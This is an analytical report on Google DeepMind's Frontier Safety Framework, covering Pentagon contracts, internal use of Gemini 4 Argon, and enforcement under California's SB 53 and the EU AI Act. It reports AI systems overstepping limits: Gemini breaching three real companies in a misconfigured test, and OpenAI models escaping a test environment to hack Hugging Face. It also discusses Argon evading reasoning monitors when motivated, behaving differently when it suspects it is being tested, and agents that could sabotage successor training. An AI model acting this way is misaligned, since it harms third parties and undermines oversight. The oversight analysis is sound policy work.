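Google would have to accept the remaining risk before giving a parks department a model that had reached the cyber critical capability level (CCL), even if the department only wanted help writing leaflets.

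Legal experts told Nolan that American authorities may already lawfully buy personal data from brokers and have AI analyze it, which could amount to mass surveillance in practice. A contract that permits every lawful use therefore permits this unless another clause effectively forbids it. The Framework adds no protection here, because none of its CCLs measures how useful a model is for surveillance.

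Google's tests under the Framework also don't measure whether Gemini is reliable enough for war. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026, argues that current models are "not robust enough" for military use, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, worries that people can't properly check hundreds of AI-selected targets in a short time. The tests measure how much dangerous help a model can give at its best, not how often it would mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier, so a good result is no evidence that the model is fit to choose targets.

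### If the Pentagon asks for weaker safeguards

Some adjustment of Gemini's safety settings would be reasonable. A filter designed for the general public shouldn't block an analyst's research on roadside bombs. If the clause covers only filters of that kind, it has little to do with the Framework.

Bullock reads it more broadly, as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful. Those safeguards could include the refusals and monitoring that Google relies on to make a dangerous model safe enough to release.

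Google could agree to such a request for a model below every CCL and TCL without further approval under the Framework. Removing the refusals from a model at the cyber CCL would change the remaining risk, so Google would have to approve the deployment on the new terms. It might do so for a small team of vetted specialists, as in the Fairwind Program, but approval for everyone on GenAI.mil would be harder to justify.

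If Google decided the risk was too high, the Framework would require it to keep safeguards that the contract, on Bullock's reading, would require it to remove. Google could avoid the conflict by not supplying the model, but the reported terms don't make clear whether it may withhold one. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms under its own Pentagon deal, which would avoid such a conflict.

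Monitoring is another difficulty. Google promises to learn from incidents after release and to revise its safety cases when necessary, but on a classified network, as on other air-gapped systems, it may learn only what the customer chooses to report. Kirsch told the BBC that Google "seems" to have limited visibility into how the Pentagon uses its AI, but officials could share incident reports with cleared Google staff without telling the public.

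### Is a lawful military user a "threat actor"?

In a footnote to version 3.1, Google defines misuse risk as the risk of "threat actors" using a model's critical capabilities to cause harm. It doesn't define "threat actor". In computer security, the term usually means a person or group that carries out hostile activity. That may include a foreign state, but normally not the customer being protected.

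The CBRN levels are the easiest to interpret. They concern help for people with low to medium resources, and the US military is not in that group.

The cyber CCL is less clear because it has no such restriction. A model reaches it if it gives enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. An attack on a power grid can cause that harm whether a criminal or a military officer launches it. Google notes that "well-resourced state actors" might be interested in a model with strong cyber abilities, but it does so to explain its security recommendation, so the remark is mainly about theft of the weights.

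Whether a model has reached the critical capability level (CCL) doesn't depend on who buys it, so Google would need a safety case even if it sold the model to the Pentagon. The customer matters at the next stage, when Google decides which harms to count in the remaining risk.

Suppose a military cyber unit has a Gemini model at the cyber CCL.

| What happens | Would it count as misuse? |
|---|---|
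| A contractor in the unit uses the model to extort money from a hospital | Yes |
| Foreign spies break into the network and use the model | Yes |
| The unit follows lawful orders and shuts down an enemy's power grid | Probably not |
| The unit's malware accidentally spreads to hospitals in a neutral country | Unclear, because the harm is severe but nobody intended it |
| The unit obeys an order that a court later rules unlawful | Unclear, though it should count |

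The misuse scenarios therefore probably don't cover lawful military operations, though they do cover many other things that could go wrong at a military customer. This reading fits Google's behavior. Fairwind gives government agencies priority access to models with fewer cyber refusals, and it would be odd for Google to treat the same agencies as threat actors.

The problem with this reading is that the Pentagon largely decides for itself what is lawful. Turner gave his colleagues the example of American strikes off the coast of Venezuela, which killed more than 150 people and which the Pentagon claimed were legal. If Google can't veto a use that the government considers lawful, the government effectively decides whether it is a threat actor. Google could address this in its safety case by estimating the harm from contested operations as well as from crime, but the Framework doesn't require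 that.

The rules on misalignment don't depend on threat actors. If a model reaches the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, Google has to consider whether the model itself might undermine human control, even if every user is obeying the law. Google's suggested safeguards include auditing the model and limiting the tools and systems it can use. On a classified network, the Pentagon would have to do much of this work or let cleared Google staff do it. These rules are the clearest grounds for applying the Framework to armed forces, and they may matter soon, because Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching this TCL.

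### What Google, the Pentagon and the objectors argue

None of the three sides has publicly argued much about the Framework, and Google defends its contracts on other grounds. A spokesperson told the BBC that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI Principles. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It can also point out that OpenAI and xAI accepted similar terms, and that refusing could hurt the company, since the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after Anthropic insisted on limits for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

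The Pentagon believes it should be free to use AI for all lawful purposes. It expects AI to help troops make better decisions in complicated situations, and Emil Michael, a senior official, argues that "speed defines victory in the AI era". Its position implies that a soldier acting lawfully is a legitimate user, not a threat actor, and that a refusal from Gemini would be a fault to correct. There is a good democratic argument for part of this, because voters can remove a government that misuses its power but can't remove Google's managers. That argument is less persuasive for classified operations that voters never hear about.

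More than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’*. They warned that harmful uses could otherwise occur without their knowledge or the power to stop them. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) also reports their concern that classified use would prevent Google from monitoring its models. Organizers reportedly sent the letter on 27 April, the day Google amended the contract.

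Some objectors wanted better terms, while others wanted no military work at all. Turner sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract wording and oversight mechanisms. He says policy staff left it unattended until Google signed the deal. He resigned in June. In May, British staff asked Google DeepMind to recognize two unions. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes one union as seeking an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on AI for electricity grids, resigned in October because she didn't want to help make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war".

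Liguori would still object if Google followed the Framework perfectly, because she opposes the purpose of the work. The complaint about monitoring is more relevant to the Framework, because Google can't know whether its safeguards are working if it can't find out what users are doing. A promise to update a safety case after incidents also has little effect if nobody reports them.

### The government's early access to Argon

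24ur reported that Google's plan for Argon's restricted launch in September 2026 included voluntary early access for the US government and a round of tester feedback.

This sounds like testing rather than operational use, since the purpose of collecting comments was to learn about the model before more people got it. It isn't evidence that the Pentagon was running Argon on its classified networks. But Google was also offering Argon through Fairwind, whose partners use the models for real security work and can include government agencies. An American agency could therefore have been using Argon under that program while other officials were still testing it.

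A few government evaluators using a model on a private system could fit the exception for trusted testers. Releasing the same model to more than a million people on GenAI.mil would fall outside that exception and require the full test, even if all of them worked for the government.

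## Does the Framework cover Google's own use of its models?

The Framework only partly covers Google's own use of its models. Google's employees may use a model that has reached a misuse CCL without the deployment mitigations that Google would have to apply before an outside release. But if a model reaches a CCL for AI research or misalignment, Google must approve its riskiest uses inside the company as well.

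### Why the misuse rules leave out employees

Version 3.1 of the Framework requires safeguards against misuse "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse a model. It says it will keep watching for insider risks, so it could change this later.

The security condition still applies inside the company. Security Level 2+ includes protection against insiders, so Google is more concerned about an employee stealing a model than misusing it. That makes some sense, because an employer can cut off an employee's access but can't recall stolen weights.

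The number of users is another argument for Google's approach. Suppose one person in a million would use Gemini for a serious attack. The Gemini app's 950 million monthly users would then include about 950 such people, while a group of 10,000 employees would have about a 1 in 100 chance of including even one.

But an employee may get a more dangerous version. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that Kavukcuoglu promised internal teams Argon "without cyber guardrails". Outside defenders must accept Fairwind's conditions to get that version, whereas the Framework requires nothing of Google's own teams beyond the usual checks and restrictions. A background check also doesn't stop an outsider who takes over an employee's account.

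### From "large scale" to "high-risk"

In version 2.0 of the Framework, introduced in February 2025, the procedure for deployment mitigations focused on misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0 added internal use that September because large-scale internal deployments "can also pose risk" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google changed the rule again in version 3.1.

| Subject | Google, version 3.0 | Google, version 3.1 |
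|---|---|---|
| Internal uses that need approval | Large-scale ones | High-risk ones |
| Levels that trigger the rule | The CCLs on AI research | The same CCLs, plus the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Misalignment | Exploratory, with no conditions for accepting the risk | Conditions for accepting the risk, plus periodic assessments |

A high-risk internal deployment is one that could "enable severe threat scenarios". Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. The new wording covers small teams better than "large scale" did, because ten researchers who let a model design its successor could do great damage. But it may leave out everyday use of the same model by thousands of employees, even though a rare failure is more likely to occur when so many people use it.

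At the TCL, Google can also accept the risk without adding safeguards if it thinks the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm. This depends on judging those tendencies correctly, which is difficult if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

A bigger weakness is that Google must run the full test before a new model's first external deployment but sets no similar deadline for internal use. Employees could therefore use a model for months before Google established that the model had reached a level requiring approval. Google promises to manage risks "as appropriate" throughout development, and it may use its own rate of progress to judge whether a model has reached the AI research levels, but neither provision sets a deadline for reaching a conclusion.

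Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon when Google announced it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained*. Google may have tested the model before they started using it, but the Framework didn't clearly require that. Setting a fixed deadline for testing, before wide internal use, would be an easy improvement.

### Which teams need approval

The internal rule covers "Google employees", so it applies to Google Research and the product units as well as Google DeepMind. Whether a team needs approval depends on what it does with the model. The table is for models that have reached the stealth TCL or one of the CCLs on AI research.

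| Team | Example of use | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's researchers | Handing over work on the next Gemini | Yes, if the model automates AI research |
| Google Research | Running AI experiments with agents | Yes, on the same condition |
| Quantum researchers | Making quantum algorithms need fewer resources | Probably not |
| Security engineers | Building Google's internal defenses | Yes |
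| Product engineers | Debugging and moving old code to a new language | Usually not, but it depends on the code |

Google lists building internal defenses as an example of high-risk use, but a model's hacking ability doesn't trigger the rule. Google could therefore give its security team a model that reaches the cyber CCL, but not the research or misalignment levels, without anyone approving the model's deployment mitigations.

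Product engineers are the hardest group to classify because seemingly routine coding work can have wide effects. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's engineers use Argon daily for debugging, designing algorithms and moving large bodies of code. Help Net Security reports that agents are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. A flaw that an agent introduced there could affect every device that runs Fuchsia. Google is still auditing and testing the rewrites, and people should review them before release whether or not the work counts as high-risk under the Framework.

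The Framework doesn't say who classifies a use. If each team decides for itself, a product manager may not realize that a coding agent needs approval. Contract programmers aren't Google employees, so a literal reading of the glossary would make their access external even if they sat beside Google's staff.

### What Google assessed for Argon

In its October report, Google examines Argon's loss-of-control risks, starting with the threat models, the CCLs and the stealth TCL. It then adds three broader assessments, which cover the automation of AI research within Google DeepMind, the loss-of-control risks from Google's models, and the alignment of those models. The alignment work includes cheating, overreach and specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the literal terms of a task but misses its purpose.

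The most serious finding was that Argon might be approaching the stealth TCL. The finding doesn't mean that Google caught Argon trying to escape control, or that the risk was the same with safeguards as without them.

Google's response included a platform for monitoring agents. Automated monitors check a model's reasoning and actions, and a dedicated team responds to problems. Google treats this monitoring as a second safeguard, after training the model to behave well.

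How much this protects Google depends mostly on two assumptions. One is that the model's written reasoning reveals what it is trying to do. Google avoids training the model directly against its monitors because that could teach it to hide its intentions. Mowshowitz notes on thezvi that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive. Doing so makes it worse at hard tasks, so monitoring should work better against a long, difficult act of sabotage than against an easy one.

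The other assumption is that Argon behaves at work as it does in tests. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Argon decides not to hijack a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, because doing so would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon made the right choice, but its concern about how researchers would see it might influence it less in a routine job, where it wouldn't expect to end up in a paper.

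### Is AI speeding up Google's research?

In the Argon report, Google answered "not significantly" and rated the risk as low for now, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's working code written by AI | More than 75 per cent |
| Code changes handed entirely to an agent | 7.5 per cent in April, 11.9 per cent in September |
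| Tasks Argon solved in an internal test | About half |
| Monthly growth of an index of Gemini's abilities, before and after 1 April 2026 | 0.091 points, then 0.118 |

Google also surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists. People still choose the direction of research, design the experiments and work out why training has gone wrong. They also check every code change before release.

The index, which combines 92 tests, is the best evidence on the acceleration CCL. It has grown about 30 per cent faster since April, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because a few months of data could easily fail to reveal a real speedup of that size. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI. That is plausible, but these causes are hard to separate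 because AI also helps staff use the extra computing power well.

The automation CCL looks further away, though the trend in delegated code changes is a poor guide to how far. Agents will handle every change in about two years if their share keeps growing by the same proportion each month, but will take more than eight years if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points. Even then, agents that write all the code wouldn't be doing all of a research team's work.

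In a Google video about Argon, Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He also said Google would be a couple of models ahead by the time the video came out. His account is more exciting than the report's, but both could be right. Gemini can help build the next Gemini without making progress much faster if progress is limited mainly by computing power or the time experiments take.

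Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, explain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) why internal use deserves its own rules. A misaligned agent that works on AI research could tamper with its successor's training or sabotage the tests meant to catch the problem. The successor might already be compromised by the time the company tested it for public release.

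They also warn that reviewers who face too much AI-written work may start to approve it without checking it properly. At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes still needed human edits, which suggests that people there were not simply approving the code. Pistillo and colleagues complain that each company chooses what to disclose and how to measure it, which makes comparisons difficult. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research work, which is a different measure from Google's 11.9 per cent.

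### The Irregular test

In May 2026 a Gemini model broke into the systems of three real companies during a test of its hacking skills. Irregular, a security firm, had asked it to retrieve information from fictional companies, but the test setup mistakenly gave the model internet access.

At least one fictional company in the test shared its name with a real one, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Gemini guessed a password in one case and found login details in public repositories in the other two. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, blames human error and adds that Gemini reportedly took no information.

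In late July, Irregular told the affected AI companies. Google said nothing publicly until 18 September, when it confirmed a Wall Street Journal report. A spokesperson said Google had notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Google had made sure the three companies knew, and that Irregular had changed its testing. She emphasized that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped", quoted in Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*.

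Google did not consider this to be misalignment, and said it had no need to announce the breaches because its safety measures had worked. That is only partly convincing, because Gemini stopped after it had already got in, and the barrier that should have kept it off the internet had failed. Gemini deserves some credit for stopping. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's Claude, which carried on after realizing that its targets were real.

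Under the Framework, Irregular's test of Gemini best fits a low-risk external deployment. The test wasn't internal, because Irregular's staff aren't Google employees, and a contractor hired to test a model is much like a trusted tester. News reports don't identify the version of Gemini, so an outsider can't tell whether Google had already run the full test on that version or needed the exception for trusted testers.

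The Framework's exception for trusted testers suggests that the test was a deployment, since the exception would be pointless if giving them a model didn't count as one. Google could argue that the test was neither an internal nor an external deployment, because the Framework defines both as "releases" and lending a model to a contractor isn't a release in the everyday sense. Adkins also called Irregular a "training partner", which sounds more like further development, a stage at which the Framework doesn't require deployment mitigations.

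The classification wouldn't have made the test safer. Google's own staff could have made the same mistake in the same exercise. They would have needed approval only if the model had reached a research or misalignment level and the exercise counted as high-risk. In practice, Google appears to do more than the Framework requires, because its safety work for Argon included hardening the isolated environments where models run. The breaches should count in later reviews, whatever Google calls them, because the Framework lists past incidents among the factors for judging misalignment risk.

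## Can anyone outside Google enforce the Framework?

California's Attorney General can probably seek a fine if Google breaks the Framework, and the European Commission can enforce legal duties that overlap with much of it. A Gmail user or a Cloud customer can't sue Google under the California or EU law for skipping a test. No regulator is publicly known to have penalized Google under these laws.

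### A policy that Google can rewrite

If no law applied, Google could change the Framework at any time. In version 3.1, Google reserves the right to change its approach and expects the document to "evolve substantially". Google also promises to assess its own adherence at least once a year, but its own governance bodies review that assessment, and it doesn't promise to publish the result. If the assessment found that Search had launched a version without the lighter check, outsiders might never hear about it.

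In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). British lawmakers could do little more than protest.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on frontier models and then asked a group of experts for a new approach.

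California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and "comply with" a framework for managing catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Google still decides what to commit to, but breaking a commitment can now be illegal.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a general model with more than 10^26 calculations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates include parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that major investors might count too. Google couldn't escape the law by having a small subsidiary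 train Gemini, because the rest of Alphabet's revenue would still count. Waymo's revenue would be part of that total, but Waymo would take on duties only if it trained a frontier model itself.

Google doesn't publish how much computing it uses to train Gemini, but Argon is unlikely to fall below the threshold. Gemini Nano almost certainly falls below it. By the rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, a phone model with 4 billion parameters would need about 4 quadrillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold.

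Google can still legally weaken the Framework. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The Attorney General also has little to enforce where the Framework says Google "may" consult outside experts, since Google complies even if it never consults any.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that private citizens cannot sue over a breach, with an exception for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. The maximum fine of $1 million is also tiny for Google, since Alphabet earned about that much revenue every minute in the third quarter of 2026.

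In the earlier example, Google released a version of Search without the lighter check. The user who consulted a lawyer still can't sue under SB 53, but she could write to the Attorney General, who could take Google to court if the model is above the computing threshold. It would be hard, though, to find out that nobody ran the check.

### Publication before release

The Framework contains no promise to publish a report for each release, but SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish one before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarize the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as this report.

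The law makes no exception for "experimental" releases. If Google released a model above the threshold today the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would break the law.

Fairwind partners, who are cyber defenders, received Argon 13 days before Google published its long safety report. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party is a deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The partners use Argon for real security work, so Google probably owed at least a summary when they received it. A short card would have been enough, so the long report's later date doesn't show that Google missed the deadline.

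### Which dangers the law covers

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Outsiders can apply these figures, whereas Google gives none for "severe". But the incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, and that list is narrower than the Framework's.

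The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Google signed in 2025, matches the Framework more closely.

| Framework domain | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help with making or releasing a weapon | Covered |
| Cyber | Attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation | Not listed | Covered |
| AI research and misalignment | A model that evades the control of its developer or user | Covered as loss of control |

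If Google skipped its manipulation tests, it could argue that SB 53 enforces only the parts of the Framework on catastrophic risks as the law defines them. The Attorney General could reply that Google published one framework and must follow all of it. The text of SB 53 somewhat supports Google's argument, because it defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

SB 53 is stricter than the Framework about rivals. It excludes information that people can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". Google could therefore cite a biology textbook that contains the same information, but not a competitor's chatbot that provides it. This affects which risks Google has to address in its framework, though it doesn't clearly stop Google from considering rivals when it decides how much protection is enough.

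### Internal use, incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 requires Google to describe how it reviews risks before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". That could include thousands of engineers using Argon for everyday coding, which may not be "high-risk" under version 3.1 of the Framework. Google must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public can't see these summaries because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

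Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Gemini's break-ins during the Irregular test would probably not qualify. For most categories of incident, the law requires physical injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and no report describes Gemini doing that. From January 2027, the office will publish an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, so readers may not learn which ones involved Google.

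The Attorney General is therefore likely to depend on reports from Google's staff. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. A Gmail engineer who notices a skipped test probably doesn't have one of these jobs, but she could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact.

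Whether employees are protected depends on their work rather than which unit employs them. If Google moved its risk assessors from Google DeepMind to a policy unit, those covered by California law would keep this protection as long as they did the same work.

### Federal contracts

SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

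Under the first clause, a contract overrides Google's promises only where the two conflict. If the Pentagon's contract requires Google to remove a safeguard it has promised to keep, the contract prevails on that point, but Google still has to test the model as promised if the contract doesn't mention testing. Outsiders can't easily check for a conflict because they have seen only fragments of the contract.

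Under the second clause, a lawful American military operation isn't a catastrophic risk in California, however much damage it does. The Framework leaves open whether such an operation would count. California's exemption wouldn't cover a foreign spy who misused the same model.

Congress could also override all of SB 53. Federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Steptoe notes that the federal government has threatened action against states whose AI rules it considers burdensome.

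### The EU AI Act and the Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, a model's provider is normally the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission lists "Google" rather than Google DeepMind as a signatory of the Code. This is consistent with a company-wide promise, but the name alone doesn't show whether the legal provider is Google LLC in the United States or a European subsidiary.

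When Google builds its own model into a product for Europeans, the model normally counts as on the market. The Act therefore applies to Gemini in Gmail even if Google never sells that version separately.

The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The model's provider must test it, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

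The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, Google undertakes to do the following:

- write a safety framework, put it into practice and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- send the AI Office a report on each model before release, explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable
- bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or Google can't find qualified ones
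- report serious incidents, with first deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm.

The Code therefore commits Google to outside evaluation much more firmly than the Framework does. Google could withdraw from the Code, but it would then have to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluations of a model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Alphabet's current rate of revenue, 3 per cent would be about $15 billion. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, into compliance.

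The Commission enforces the Act, not the Framework. If Google broke a Framework promise that went beyond the Act, the Commission might have no case. But a signatory that didn't follow its own safety framework would struggle to use the Code as proof of compliance.

A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model, as some Google Cloud customers do, is a "downstream provider" under the EU AI Act and can file a complaint with the AI Office about an infringement of the Act. The Act doesn't give that right to a person who uses Gemini in Search.

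The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. A version of Gemini adapted for an army's targeting software would fall outside it, but the ordinary Gemini model would stay covered even if an army also used it.

### New York and Illinois

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

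These laws are unlikely to change which Google products have legal protection, because they also focus on the developer of a frontier model. But they give more states a reason to look at Google's records, and Google could face several fines for a breach instead of one.

### How far the laws reach inside Google

The table assumes that the models in question are above the computing thresholds, except for Nano.

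| Part of Google, or use of Gemini | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Covered as part of the developer | Covered as part of the provider |
| Gemini app, Search, Workspace, Chrome and Android | Covered through the model | Covered through the model, if available in the EU |
| Gemini Nano | Almost certainly below the threshold | Probably below the threshold for systemic risk |
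| Google Cloud | Google keeps its duties as developer | Same, and some customers can complain |
| Use by Google's employees | Covered, with confidential summaries to the state | Less clear for a model that never leaves the company |
| US government contracts | Covered unless the contract strictly conflicts | Exclusively military or security systems excluded |
| Waymo and Isomorphic Labs | Revenue counts, but no duties unless they train a frontier model | No duties unless they are providers themselves |

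Neither law treats Search or Workspace as a separate company with its own duty to test Gemini. Google can decide which unit does the testing, but it can't excuse a missed test by saying another unit was responsible.

### Which document Google relies on

SB 53 can turn the Framework's promises into legal duties only if Google uses the Framework to comply with the law. It probably does, though Google doesn't say so in version 3.1. That version's only reference to SB 53 is a footnote link to another company's web page.

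That page introduces the Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document Anthropic wrote to meet California's requirement. OpenAI has also published a separate document, but according to frontierrisk, Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have.

The wording of version 3.1 also suggests that Google wrote it with both sets of rules in mind.

| Legal text | Requirement | Matching passage in version 3.1 |
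|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Explain when a model is "substantially modified" enough for a new report | Google checks "whether a substantial modification has been made" |
| SB 53 | Review the framework at least once a year | Google will review it "at least once a year" |
| Code | Reassess the framework if its adequacy, or the company's adherence, is materially undermined | Almost the same wording |
| Code | Define responsibilities across all levels of the organization | Responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" |

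The Framework doesn't perfectly match SB 53's requirements. The law requires a company to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the Framework mentions incident response only briefly. It also gives little detail on national and international standards. Google may have explained these subjects elsewhere.

SB 53 requires "clear and conspicuous" publication on the company's website, so a separate California document should be easy to find. There doesn't appear to be one, which is fairly good evidence that Google uses the Framework to comply with SB 53. We can't infer the same for Europe, because Google could have given the AI Office a fuller confidential version.

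frontierrisk tentatively welcomes the single document. If Google had two, it could put ambitious promises in the voluntary one and only the legal minimum in the other, then break the ambitious ones without risking a fine. The drawback is that every firm promise in a single document becomes a legal risk. This may help explain why Google deleted the claim that it could "reliably" prevent unacceptable deployments, although Google hasn't given that reason.

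### Lawsuits on other grounds

People can sue Google over Gemini without relying on the Framework. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups want to block the companies from developing AI models. The groups rely on California's law against unfair business practices, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

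Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Google defendant as Google LLC and reports that no court had ruled on the claims as of the day after the filing. The nonprofits object to developing frontier models at all, so Google could lose the case even if it had followed the Framework exactly.

Parents in California have also sued Google, alleging that Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide, which she did not attempt. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* lists claims including defective design, negligence and a breach of the state's law on companion chatbots. The family's lawyers say the girl first came across Gemini in Google Search. A Google spokesperson said the company had built its crisis-hotline protections into its AI search features. The Framework doesn't cover harm to one person, so the family's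 claims rest on other law. Someone complaining that Google skipped a biological-weapons test doesn't have that route to court.

State governments have so far focused on OpenAI. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the July attack in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival AI company. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices.

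That case still matters for Google. Bonta blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, and a flawed setup also caused Irregular's test of Gemini to go wrong. Google's incident was much smaller and the model stopped, which may explain why Bonta has announced no similar case. But a state could use the same laws against Google if it misled the public about its safety work, and the state wouldn't be bound by SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

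### Outside testers, auditors and ratings

Outside testers can learn things about a model that they couldn't learn from reading the Framework. Google arranged outside testing of Argon in all three misuse domains, but Argon's safety report has no section on outside testing for the loss-of-control levels, although outsiders may have contributed in other ways. This omission is important because staff use of Gemini is the area where Google has the most private information and outsiders are least able to check it.

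Outside testers can report that a model is dangerous, but the Framework gives them no power to stop its release. They also test the version and safeguards that Google gives them, so a good result for Argon in the spring wouldn't show that Search still used the same filter in the autumn.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, Google and five other companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could see what testers can't, such as whether anyone approved a launch or skipped a check. But the accord is voluntary, so neither a customer nor a court could use it to make Google open its records.

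Anyone can publish an independent rating, but the raters see little. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Google DeepMind a C in its AI Safety Index. It based its grades mainly on public documents and companies' survey answers. The grade covers the company's safety work as a whole, not just the Framework, and predates version 3.1.

frontierrisk's review of version 3.1 is more useful on the text itself. It praises the earlier thresholds and stronger security, but criticizes Google for not specifying when outside experts would take part or what information they would get. It points out that Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions. A reviewer can spot a missing promise like this from the text, but not whether Google has kept the promises it did make.

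California is trying to build a profession that could check compliance. Governor Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813*, describes these organizations as able to judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum.

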